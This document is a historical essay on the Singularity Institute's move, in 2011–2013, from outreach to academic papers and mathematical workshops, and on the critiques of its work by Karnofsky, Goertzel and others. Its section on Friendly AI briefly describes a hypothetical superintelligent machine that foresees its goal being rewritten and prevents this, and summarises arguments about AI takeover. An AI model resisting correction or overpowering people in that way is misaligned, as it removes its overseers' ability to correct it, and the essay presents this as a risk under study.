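# The Singularity Institute's turn to papers, workshops and mathematical research, 2011–2013

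## The Singularity Institute at the start of 2011

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity that warned of danger from machines far more intelligent than people and hoped to work out in advance how to build them safely. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. In its first decade it ran a popular conference and an online community and published long essays on the web, but little of its work appeared in the academic literature. Several outsiders who took the subject seriously complained that this work was speculation nobody outside the institute could check. Between 2011 and 2013 the staff turned to writing for academic publishers, sold the conference, and invited mathematicians to workshops on problems that grew out of their worry about AI. Whether the new work answered the complaint can be judged without first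 settling whether the institute was right about AI.

### The first ten years

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to its *Strategic Plan* (2011). An online chronology, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, dates the founding to 27 July and gives the purpose stated on the institute's tax forms, which was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the founders meant to build the AI themselves. In 2001 they started a programming language for it, Flare, which they dropped in 2003. By 2010 the institute's official purpose was broader and more modest, covering the theory of safe self-improving AI and support for a community of researchers.

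The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. The investor Peter Thiel began supporting it that winter by offering to match up to $100,000 of other people's donations. Tyler Emerson ran the organisation from 2004 until early 2009, when Michael Vassar became president.

The change of leader ended the institute's only venture into practical AI engineering. In 2008 it had helped fund the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, held the title of Director of Research at the institute. Goertzel (2010) recalled in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog, and that the relationship faded once Vassar took over. He stayed on as an adviser.

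### People, money and projects

The fullest account of the institute at the time of the turn comes from an interview in February 2011. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, questioned Jasen Murray and other staff. Karnofsky published his notes with corrections from Murray and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey. All the figures in the notes are rough.

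| Person | Work in February 2011 | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder | Two books on rationality for general readers | $80,000 a year |
| Michael Vassar, president | Plan for a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet | $60,000 a year |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | Operations | about $50,000 a year |
| Anna Salamon | Getting the group's ideas into academic outlets | $36,000 a year |
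| Carl Shulman | The same, with Salamon | no figure in the notes |
| Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk | A paper and demonstrations for a conference on AGI at Google | room, board and $1,500 a month |
| Jasen Murray | The visiting fellows programme | room, board and $1,500 a month |

The institute spent around $500,000 a year. Its income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel gave $250,000, or between a third and a half. The staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money. They said they were still laying the groundwork, and that a real project to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

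The table shows that the best-paid staff spent little of their time on the problem the charity was named for. The staff listed theory first among their activities, but the founder was writing books for the public, the president's favourite project concerned fields like nutrition, and Salamon and Shulman were working on academic outreach. Short-term fellows did much of the theoretical work. The staff focused on books and outreach to attract people from whom they could later form a research team. That may have been sensible, but it left them with few results to show in the meantime.

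The Singularity Summit, a yearly conference first held at Stanford University in May 2006, was one of three activities that brought the institute most of its audience. "Singularity" here means the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, after which the future becomes very hard to foresee. Yudkowsky credited the idea to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. The magazine Reason (2007) reported about 600 people at the second Summit, and by 2011 attendance was about 1,000. Speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The event made a small profit. It was less useful as evidence of support because, as Karnofsky pointed out in the interview, few of the many impressive speakers had endorsed the institute's mission.

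Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, in February 2009 and soon finished the Sequences there, a very long series of essays on rationality and AI. In 2011 the site drew over 100,000 unique visitors a month, and readers met in local groups in London, New York and more than twenty other places. Many of the institute's volunteers and donors found the institute through LessWrong.

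The visiting fellows programme had begun in June 2009. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), an invitation on LessWrong, offered volunteers a stay of one week to three months, with flights, room and board paid. In early 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, and staff estimated that it almost paid for itself in donations. The fellows were then trying to model friendliness formally and thinking about why humanity sees no sign of other civilisations. Murray said the current version would finish at the end of March and a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" would replace it.

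The institute's management was weak, as the people involved later admitted. In November 2009 Willey, then an intern, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. The loss was more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080, a comparison Karnofsky made in May 2012 in a long critical essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments under the essay, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was director by the end of the year, recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice before. Another commenter remembered that the fellows programme scored its members on LessWrong points and conference papers, but gave no credit for administrative work beyond tidying the house and giving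 people lifts.

### Two ideas: intelligence explosion and Friendly AI

An intelligence explosion is a conjectured process in which AI systems improve AI systems, leading quickly to intelligence far above the human level. The reasoning is that designing software takes intelligence, so a program that does it better than its makers can design a better program, which can then design an even better one.

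Suppose a program needs a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor does the same amount of design work in six months, the one after it in three, and so on. After ten redesigns, which take just under two years in total, the latest program works about a thousand times as fast as the first. But if each redesign takes twice as much work as the one before, each still lasts a year, and the same gain takes ten years. Much of the dispute over the intelligence explosion is about how fast the design problem gets harder as the designers get better, and in 2011 nobody had good measurements of that.

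Friendly AI is the institute's name for a very powerful AI whose goals are reliably compatible with human interests. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate road deaths, for example, could achieve it by keeping everybody off the roads. If the machine were weak, somebody would notice, switch it off and rewrite the goal. A machine much cleverer than its owners might foresee the rewriting and prevent it, because with a new goal it would no longer eliminate road deaths. The goal therefore has to be right before the machine becomes powerful.

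The goal also has to stay right as the system rewrites itself many times during an intelligence explosion. If the goal slips a little with each rewrite, it might end up far from where it started. In the February 2011 interview, the staff said that a main question of their theory was how a program could keep modifying its own source code while holding a constant overall goal. Much of the mathematics of 2012 and 2013 grew out of that question.

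### The argument in six steps

Karnofsky's essay of 2012 has a short version of the institute's case, which he presented as his own impression of what its people believed:

1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will create an AGI, by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. This AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each possible state of the world, and it will act so as to get the highest score.
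3. Its superior intelligence will give it the power to reshape the world for that purpose, and humans will not be able to stop it.
4. So it matters enormously whether the utility function fits reasonably well with what humans want. A Friendly AGI would change the world for the better, and an Unfriendly one would in effect wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. Without great care the function will be Unfriendly, because the things that humans value are a tiny part of all the things that are possible.
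6. Someone must therefore develop a theory of Friendliness in time for the first powerful AGI. Whoever has the theory can build the machine or pass the theory on to those who will.

This list does not mention the intelligence explosion by name. Goertzel's October 2010 reconstruction puts it near the centre. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, and human values are so complex and fragile that a rough copy of them would not be good enough. A "hard takeoff", his term for a very rapid explosion, is fairly likely once machines reach a certain level, and one that starts from anything other than a provably Friendly design will probably end badly for humanity.

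Someone who thinks self-improvement will be slow has a strong reply to Goertzel's version of the argument, but could accept all six of Karnofsky's steps, since a machine might become too powerful to stop over thirty years as well as over two. Both men had to write the argument out themselves. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he asked readers to send him a link if a clear statement of the argument existed. Karnofsky knew of one page on the institute's website that summarised its views, but found that it skipped important steps.

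### What the institute had published

The *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 lists six foundational publications. The oldest, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), is a book-length web document. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is a proposal to give an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and had thought for longer. *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) is about rational choice when others can predict what one will choose. The other three are a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk (2008), a technical piece on expected utility (2009) and a short paper on the drives that AI systems might develop (2010).

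In ten years, only three pieces had passed peer review, the check by independent specialists that academic publishers normally require. All were chapters by Yudkowsky in edited books: the 2008 chapter, one on levels of organisation in intelligence, and one on the mental biases that distort judgments of global risk. The chapters appeared in two books, each with a co-editor familiar with the institute. Goertzel co-edited one, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited the other. Bostrom shared the institute's concern with threats to human survival, though according to Goertzel he did not accept its strongest claims. There were also a few conference papers, and by February 2011 de Blanc had submitted another.

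The staff gave Karnofsky two reasons for the thin record. They had often changed direction, as with Flare, and abandoned projects before the work could impress anyone. They were also wary of patents and commercial products, because knowledge that helped people build AGI could help them build unsafe AGI. That concern is some reason to withhold engineering methods, but it does little to explain why so few specialists had reviewed the argument that AGI was dangerous, since publishing a warning reveals no design.

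### The critics

Goertzel wrote in 2010 that he had not yet seen a clear logical argument that building advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky held that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. At the interview the following February, he said he saw few achievements he would call impressive. In November 2011, a LessWrong reader asked Muehlhauser how he was going to address the *perceived and actual lack of* rigour, and asserted that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research.

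It would have been hard for the institute to dismiss these critics as hostile or uninformed. Goertzel was one of its advisers, Karnofsky told the staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views, and the reader was using the institute's own website.

### Main events, February 2011 to December 2013

- **February 2011:** Karnofsky interviews the institute's staff for GiveWell.
- **May–June 2011:** Karnofsky debates the institute's work with one of its donors, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) made public.
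- **August 2011:** The institute issues its *Strategic Plan*, with research on open problems in Friendly AI as the first of three strategies.
- **November 2011:** Muehlhauser becomes executive director.
- **11 May 2012:** Karnofsky publishes *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong.
- **11–18 November 2012:** The institute holds its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection.
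- **6 December 2012:** Singularity University, a separate organisation, announces that it has acquired the Singularity Summit.
- **30 January 2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- **April 2013:** MIRI holds its second workshop and announces a shift from public outreach to mathematical research.
- **27 October 2013:** Karnofsky questions Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about their plans, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

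## What the critics asked for, and five tests of an answer

Before Karnofsky looked closely at the Singularity Institute, he had a general worry about charities that try to prevent human extinction. In an August 2010 comment on the GiveWell blog, he wrote that the usual arguments for funding them would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. If billions of future lives are at stake, almost any attempt to save them looks worth funding, even a hopeless one. He preferred projects that aim for some tangible result fairly soon, because the people in charge get feedback earlier and can find out that they were wrong. Much of what he asked of the institute over the next two years was a substitute for that kind of check.

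### The interview of February 2011

Karnofsky already agreed before the interview that an unfriendly AI could end the human race, but he doubted that the institute's particular work would help prevent it. Since he knew little about AI, he put little weight on his own doubt and looked at how better-informed people behaved. According to his notes, the famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally disagreed for reasons similar to his own.

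The staff pointed to Thiel and Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, had found nobody, and was now a donor. Karnofsky was interested and wanted to talk to Tallinn. But he suggested that rebuttals were lacking because the people best placed to write them were not paying attention.

So he asked for impressive achievements, meaning things that many people had tried to do and few had managed, such as a patent, a strong publication or a commercially viable invention. The institute's existing publications were in philosophy, and he doubted that they were relevant. He suggested that people with unique insights into AGI ought to be able to produce a good speech recogniser or translation program along the way. He didn't think the mission required any of this, but he thought rare ability ought to show up somewhere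 that strangers could see it, and that aiming for such a result would hold the staff accountable to "something other than your own intuitions".

The staff accepted the principle and said that their push to publish in traditional academic journals and their search for more prestigious affiliations were both such challenges. They also hoped that the Persistent Problems Group, Vassar's proposed panel of experts, would demonstrate their general competence. They objected only to the patents and products, on safety grounds, but Karnofsky doubted that a translation program carried much risk.

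Tallinn raised a better objection in May, in the exchange that GiveWell published. He compared the situation to a terminal illness, and asking for commercial by-products to insisting that the cure also be useful for something else. His objection was fair, since a good translation program would have shown that the staff could write software, but not whether their ideas on Friendly AI were sound. Still, Karnofsky had a real problem, because he was struggling, as he admitted on the call, to find any way to evaluate the team. Tallinn, a programmer for most of his life, had met them and could vouch for their intelligence, but that didn't help donors who hadn't met them.

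Some of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. By that argument, the institute would never have needed to show that its work was any good. Karnofsky called it "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by threatening a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying to avoid. In the February interview the two sides had also agreed to rule out this argument, and the staff said that others might make it on their behalf but they did not.

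### Questions to the new director, November 2011

When Muehlhauser invited questions on LessWrong that November, several readers asked how anyone could tell whether the institute was making progress. One asked what measure it used. Someone quoted Karnofsky's remarks about speech recognition and translation.

The reader who complained about a lack of rigour made the most precise case. Yudkowsky had recently said at the Singularity Summit that most of what one needs to know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI in general. If so, the reader argued, ordinary AI and machine learning researchers should be able to recognise good work from the institute, and they did not. Its listed publications, including *Timeless Decision Theory*, were mostly high-level arguments that fell short of what such researchers expect. The reader also thought the institute's poor reputation would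 hamper Muehlhauser's plan to recruit through professors.

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, replied that he believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Another reader asked which research he meant. Miller, who was writing a book on the Singularity, named Yudkowsky's writings, a paper by Shulman and Bostrom on how hard AI is to create, and a paper by Shulman on arms races.

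Shulman then gave a longer list of people who valued the institute's work. The philosopher David Chalmers had called its decision theory a major advance, though he was frustrated that the staff had not done more to explain it to academic philosophers. Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had found the institute's work helpful in their own. Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue University, had named *Creating Friendly AI* as one of three inspirations for his dissertation, along with books by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. Shulman conceded that these people were a minority and that the institute was poorly integrated with universities.

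Chalmers's opinion is the most valuable item on the list, since he was a leading philosopher judging a specific piece of work. But readers had only Shulman's word for this opinion and most of the others. Several of the people named were also friends or collaborators of the institute. Most were philosophers, although the question was about researchers in AI and machine learning.

Wei Dai, a LessWrong regular who had published an attack on the security protocol SSH2, raised a different worry in the same discussion. He feared that someone would prove an AI design safe, and that the proof would later turn out to contain a mistake or rest on the wrong formal definition of safety. Cryptographers still make both kinds of error after decades of writing such proofs, and he expected proofs about AI to be harder. Karnofsky quoted this comment six months later.

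### Karnofsky's essay of May 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He thought that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than giving. He had three objections to the case for its work:

1. Even an AI with a Friendly goal would be extraordinarily dangerous. Suppose that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the formal argument for its safety and found it airtight. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because nobody would have been able to experiment first.
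2. The institute neglected "tool" AI, software that works out the options and displays them, as Google Maps does with routes, and leaves the acting to people.
3. The institute's scenario needed many specific things to go a certain way. Specialised programs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He put the chance that the whole distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant above 90 per cent too.

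Neither percentage rests on a calculation, and Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the first. He thought the institute's case was too vague to refute, because he could imagine many replies to each objection and could not tell which the staff would defend.

The second half of the essay is about the organisation. Karnofsky normally judged charities by whether they were repeating something that had worked before. The institute was trying something new, so he had to judge the people, and he had several complaints.

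The first concerned their arguments. The staff had produced "enormous quantities of public argumentation", and he had read a very large part of it without finding a clear response to his three objections. Since raising awareness of the danger was one of their main goals, he took this as evidence about their general competence.

The institute also had few impressive endorsements. Supporters often mentioned Thiel and Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had not seen either of them agree on the record with the institute's specific views, and from watching them speak, he suspected they disagreed. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, which would be odd for somebody who expected AGI to be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety comes from transparency and strong institutions. A clear statement from either man would have shifted Karnofsky's view somewhat.

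He also criticised what he called resistance to feedback loops, which are regular outside checks that show an organisation whether its work succeeds. He granted that the staff had become more open, with a strategic plan and monthly updates. But he found that they had committed to being judged only on basic goals, like a new website, and vague ones, like "publish more papers". He thought they preferred people naturally drawn to their ideas over people critical of them.

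Karnofsky's fourth complaint was that the staff and their supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, meaning unusually good at reasoning and making decisions, and were preparing to train other people. Supporters offered him the Sequences as evidence. He had read most of them and enjoyed them, but he pointed out that writing good essays on what makes a great basketball player doesn't show that the writer can play. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, prizes or clear innovations. He also worried that people who think their critics are simply less rational have little reason to improve their own arguments.

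Finally, he thought most of the institute's activities had little to do with its purpose. The staff wanted a theory of Friendly AI but spent their time on LessWrong posts, popular books and rationality training. Perhaps they hoped that a more rational public would eventually support the cause. If so, he argued, it was even more important to test whether the staff had any special rationality to teach. He was also bothered by the 2009 theft and the lack of a satisfactory public account of it.

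He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and said better achievements or endorsements might also change his mind.

### Being correct and being relevant

Suppose a mathematician proves that no program of a certain kind will ever change its own goal. A second mathematician can check the proof line by line, and if every line follows, the theorem is correct. But the second mathematician may know no more than anyone else about whether the theorem matters for AI safety, which depends on things such as whether anybody will build a program of that kind and whether "goal" in the theorem covers what people are afraid of losing.

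Dai's comment about cryptography makes the same distinction between errors of logic, such as a mistake in a proof, and errors about the world, such as a bad definition of safety. Karnofsky extended it with three failures that checking the proof would not catch. The definition might fail to capture the values the programmers had in mind. It might capture them perfectly, but the values themselves might be catastrophic in a way that nobody foresaw. Or the AI might have the right values and a faulty picture of the world, which becomes apparent only after it has changed a great deal.

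Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had pressed the point about relevance during the May 2011 call with Tallinn. Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened.

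Peer review mostly assesses whether work is correct and whether specialists find it interesting. A referee for a logic journal can judge a theorem well but has no reason to ask whether it will help anyone build a safer machine. A paper in such a journal would therefore partly answer the reader who complained of a lack of rigour, but it would not address Amodei's doubt.

### The five tests

The critics never drew up a list, but most of what they wanted fits under five headings.

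**Clear argument.** Goertzel had asked in 2010 for a link to a clear statement of the institute's case, and in 2012 Karnofsky still thought the case too vague to rebut. An answer passes this test if opponents, even unconvinced ones, can say exactly which step they reject and then find the institute's defence of it. Greater length doesn't help and may make this harder, as it did when supporters referred newcomers to the Sequences.

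**Outside judgment.** The November question about academics and Karnofsky's complaint about endorsements both came from a demand for outside judgment. A judge has to understand the subject, have no obligation to the institute and be free to reach an unfavourable verdict. Few people in 2012 met all three conditions, because those who knew the arguments well were often the institute's friends. Anonymous referees are independent, but the public usually learns only whether a paper was accepted.

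**Stated goals.** Karnofsky wanted the institute to commit to measures by which it would be judged, and so did the reader who asked how it measured progress. A goal counts if the staff announce it beforehand and could fail to reach it.

**Contact with evidence.** Karnofsky made this demand in a comment in August 2010 and again in his complaint about feedback loops. It is the hardest of the five to apply, because nobody could experiment on a superintelligent machine in 2012. But people can test smaller claims by checking proofs, comparing predictions with events, and trying out ideas on existing programs. Checking a proof gives quick, strict feedback on whether it is correct, but not on whether the mathematics describes any real machine, so a theorem can pass only part of this test.

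**Work that fits the mission.** Karnofsky complained that the staff spent most of their time on things other than the mission. This test conflicts with the others, because the easiest way to win praise from a field is to work on what the field already values. A successful speech recogniser, for example, would have brought the institute outside judgment and plenty of evidence while contributing almost nothing to Friendly AI.

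| Test | What would pass | What would only look like passing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear argument | A written case with its premises laid out and replies to the main objections | More essays, or an old argument with better typesetting and more references |
| Outside judgment | Independent specialists who examine a particular piece of work and give a verdict on it | Famous donors, conference speakers, or praise from friends |
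| Stated goals | A dated target, and a later report on whether the staff met it | "Publish more papers", or a list of activities compiled afterwards |
| Contact with evidence | A claim that a proof check, prediction or experiment could overturn, and a change of course if it does | Facts that fit the theory but would fit its rivals equally well |
| Work that fits the mission | Most staff time on work with a definite route to safer AI | Good work on another subject, or work that shares only its vocabulary with AI safety |

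None of the five tests covers the staff's alleged superior rationality. Readers can judge their arguments and results without deciding how rational the staff are, and a claim to superior rationality wouldn't make up for results that failed.

These tests are also less demanding than Karnofsky's standard. He was looking for an outstanding place to give money and compared the institute with every other charity, so it could pass all five tests and still be a poor choice by his standard.

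### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser read a draft of the essay before it appeared. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had not clearly explained in writing. He replied in full on 10 July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012).

Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and quoted the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to describe a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hallquist had filled the gaps in Yudkowsky's case with his own best guesses and still ended up with very little. Muehlhauser also accepted that the institute lacked impressive endorsements, and said that as far as he knew it had never tried very hard to get them. He thought that he and his colleagues were more rational than most people but had often overestimated themselves, and that the leaders had often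 been irrational about developing the organisation. He said the institute now had better financial controls and had won court judgments against the two former employees behind the theft.

He disputed most of the rest:

- **The danger of a Friendly AI.** The institute had always said that Friendly AI was very hard. But not trying would almost certainly produce an unfriendly one, so Karnofsky's objection had force only if there was a safer alternative. For Muehlhauser that reduced it to the question of tool AI, which Yudkowsky had answered in a separate post in June.
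- **The unlikely scenario.** The case for the institute did not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion. Machines would eventually perform most tasks, they would not necessarily do things people like, and research now could improve the odds. A Friendly AI team would not commit itself to a single theory. Part of its expertise would be in judging which research was likely to stay relevant.
- **Endorsements.** The leading AI textbook devoted several pages to AI risk and Friendly AI and discussed Yudkowsky's work, which Muehlhauser thought more impressive than the celebrity endorsements on the institute's donation page.
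- **Commercial products.** These would generally be large distractions from the mission.
- **Rationality.** Research in cognitive science had found that rationality predicts success in life only weakly, so a lack of wealth and prizes proved little.
- **Activities that did not fit the goal.** A research team needed a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted people who cared about the problem. Until very recently the institute had had neither, so it had built an audience first, through LessWrong, the Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky was publishing online.

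His answer on the unlikely scenario is the weakest. He responds to the worry that the research will turn out irrelevant by promising to hire people who are good at judging relevance, but outsiders have no obvious way to check whether they are. His defence of the audience-building is reasonable, but it could excuse any amount of delay unless the institute also said when the research would start.

Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should test itself wherever it could, but said this was very hard for an organisation concerned with long-term forecasting, since a forecast that takes thirty years to come true or fail cannot provide a tight feedback loop. In the same passage he mentioned the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, which did much the same kind of forecasting and had many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards for Bostrom. So although the thirty-year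 wait explains why nobody could yet check the institute's predictions, it doesn't explain why so few outsiders had checked its reasoning.

In the comments on *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky granted that several of his criticisms lost force if the institute's mission was as broad as Muehlhauser said. But he thought a group that aims to reduce the risks of AI by whatever means seem best had to be more impressive to deserve the same trust as a group with a narrow purpose, because others have much less to judge it by. A group with a narrow purpose can say what it will deliver and when, and others can compare it with rivals and criticise what it produces. By this reasoning, the institute would be easier to judge if it narrowed its work to definite research problems.

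Muehlhauser designated three texts as the official response: this reply, Yudkowsky's post on tool AI, and his own comment from May about improvements at the institute. Together they came to 13,940 words, a little over a quarter of what Karnofsky had offered to read. One commenter had shown the reply to a group of sceptics and reported that one of them summarised it as "yes we are bad but we will improve". That summary is unfair to the reply on the points Muehlhauser disputed, but it is close to what he wrote about the organisational complaints.

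### What came before the essay

The institute had begun to change well before May 2012. Its academic outreach was under way by the February 2011 interview, the *Strategic Plan* came out that August, and the institute hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow in September.

In his comment of May 2012, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since then. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He had written a list of open research problems, and the institute had contracted the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain timeless decision theory in a leading philosophy journal. Muehlhauser was an interested party, and some of the changes he listed were forecasts. But such projects take months to arrange, and Karnofsky acknowledged in his essay that new leaders were trying to address some of his complaints.

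So his essay cannot have started the turn, though it may have influenced the workshops and the shift to mathematics that followed. The staff may still have been responding to outside pressure, because Goertzel and Karnofsky had both criticized the institute before the *Strategic Plan* appeared. There was also pressure from inside. Muehlhauser recalled that as an intern he was uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see the institute from the inside, and that he was not the only one there who felt this way.

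## Publishing in academic venues: what appeared and who checked it

Early in 2011, around the time he came to the institute as an intern, Muehlhauser wrote a long guide on LessWrong to getting its ideas into mainstream journals, noting that it had never published in an established one. Soon afterwards he posted the opposite case, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011), whose title uses the institute's old initials. He argued that essays and drafts on the web had drawn more attention and done more good than journal versions. He also said that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, that editors disliked novelty and that reviewers were biased. He thought it was easier to influence established academics who had already got past these obstacles, as Shulman was doing.

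Several commenters disagreed. One said that a paper usually ends up much better after referees criticize it. He also thought that people who don't know a subject well are right to trust reviewed papers more, because referees stop authors from misdescribing other people's work. Another agreed with Muehlhauser about the delay and estimated that journals took well over a year on average to print a paper.

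A third quoted a critic who had noticed that believers in the Singularity rarely wrote for peer-reviewed journals, and who compared their work to "cargo cult science", the physicist Richard Feynman's phrase for research that copies the outward forms of science without the substance. Somebody fairly replied that the psychologists Feynman was mocking did publish papers, so papers alone would not have answered the critic.

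By August 2011 the Singularity Institute had decided in favour of publishing, and its plan put "public-facing research" first among the priorities for 2011 and 2012. The institute expected this research to advance its mission directly and to increase its credibility, which would help it raise money and work with the most talented researchers.

In June 2012 Muehlhauser, then director, gave a fuller list of reasons on LessWrong after a contributor argued that papers were a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI. He said that busy scientists get many eccentric manuscripts and use peer review to decide what to read. Papers would show them that the institute could do serious research. Writing papers also forced the staff to be clearer and to connect their ideas to existing work. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal on coherent extrapolated volition, for example, cited nobody, although philosophers had long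 discussed similar ideas.

In the same discussion he said that almost all the thinking about Friendly AI happened in conversations and on mailing lists. He noticed that he had not thought to list original research among the papers' purposes. So most of the papers were careful accounts of positions the staff already held. Referees could make these accounts clearer and more accurate but were unlikely to change the positions.

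### Who reviews what

The institute's writing appeared in five kinds of venue, and acceptance means something different in each. The table lists the usual practices, though individual editors vary.

| Venue | Who normally decides | What acceptance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences on computing and philosophy, 2009–2010 | Organisers, often from an abstract | The topic suits the meeting |
| Proceedings of the yearly conference on AGI, 2011–2012 | A committee of researchers who read the short paper | People already interested in AGI find it competent |
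| Edited books | The editors, sometimes with outside readers | The chapter suits a book whose subject the editors chose |
| Journals | An editor advised by referees, usually anonymous | Specialists in the journal's field see no fatal fault |
| The institute's own technical reports and working papers | The institute | Nothing about outside opinion |

Journals provided the strongest review, but how strong depended largely on the field. A referee for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* may know a lot about minds but very little about software. Reviewers for the AGI conference understood the subject, but they belonged to a small community in which the institute was well known, and Goertzel, one of the institute's advisers, co-edited the 2012 proceedings. None of the papers from these years appeared at the large machine learning conferences, where the researchers whose silence had bothered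 the institute's critics published their work.

Authors could also choose who reviewed their work by choosing where to submit it. Muehlhauser said in the June 2012 discussion that if a journal wanted thirty hours of revisions that didn't improve a paper, the institute would not publish there. It could refuse because its staff, unlike most academics, didn't need to publish in particular journals for their careers. But the public doesn't learn how many journals rejected a paper. Muehlhauser expected that *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, might reject an article he had written with Bostrom as too philosophical. The only article by the pair on the institute's publication list appeared in 2014 in *Think*, a philosophy journal.

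In one case, the institute judged a paper itself. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced a $1,000 prize for Bill Hibbard's "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", from that year's AGI conference at Oxford. The institute's publication list now includes that paper and a second by Hibbard from the same conference. The institute awarded the prize, so the prize is not evidence of what outsiders thought of the institute's work.

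### Did 2012 beat all earlier years?

In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser reviewed the priorities of 2011 and claimed "more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined", though he added that publishers had delayed some of the papers until 2013. He had forecast this result in May 2012. The claim is one of the few from this period that outsiders can check by counting.

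MIRI's publication list gives the year and venue of each publication. The current list may not be the one Muehlhauser had in mind. It also does not show how each venue reviewed its papers, so the table below counts publications by type of venue, using the years in the list.

| Year on the list | Journal articles | Book chapters | Conference papers | Own reports, drafts and preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
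| 2001–2008 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2011 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **All years to 2011** | **0** | **3** | **11** | **9** |
| 2012 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2013 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

The claim that 2012 produced more papers than all earlier years combined is true only for journal articles, of which there were none before 2012. Across all outside venues, there were six papers in 2012 and fourteen in the earlier years. Excluding conference papers, there were three in 2012 and three in the earlier years.

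Muehlhauser didn't name the delayed papers, but the most likely candidates are the four that the list dates to 2013 and places with outside publishers. Three are chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer book of essays, including the survey of the intelligence explosion that Muehlhauser wrote with Salamon. The fourth is an article on safety engineering by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. Adding these four to the 2012 total gives ten papers against fourteen if conference papers are included, and seven against three if they aren't.

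The claim is accurate if "peer-reviewed" covers only journals and books, and if a paper counts in the year its authors expected it to appear. Both choices are defensible, but a donor reading the newsletter would probably not have guessed either. The delay also shows why journals frustrated the staff, since much of the output was still with publishers a year and a half after the plan.

When the Springer book came out, MIRI credited four of the twenty chapters to its researchers and associates. One of the four was an abridgement of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk.

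Six papers in a year was still a real improvement for a small charity. Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the institute, wrote or co-wrote half of them. Two of his were the articles in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, which ran back to back in one issue. Both dealt at least partly with uploading, the idea of copying a human mind onto a computer. They were respectable publications but only loosely related to how to give an AI safe goals. Two of the other papers were Hibbard's, and without them the year's total is four.

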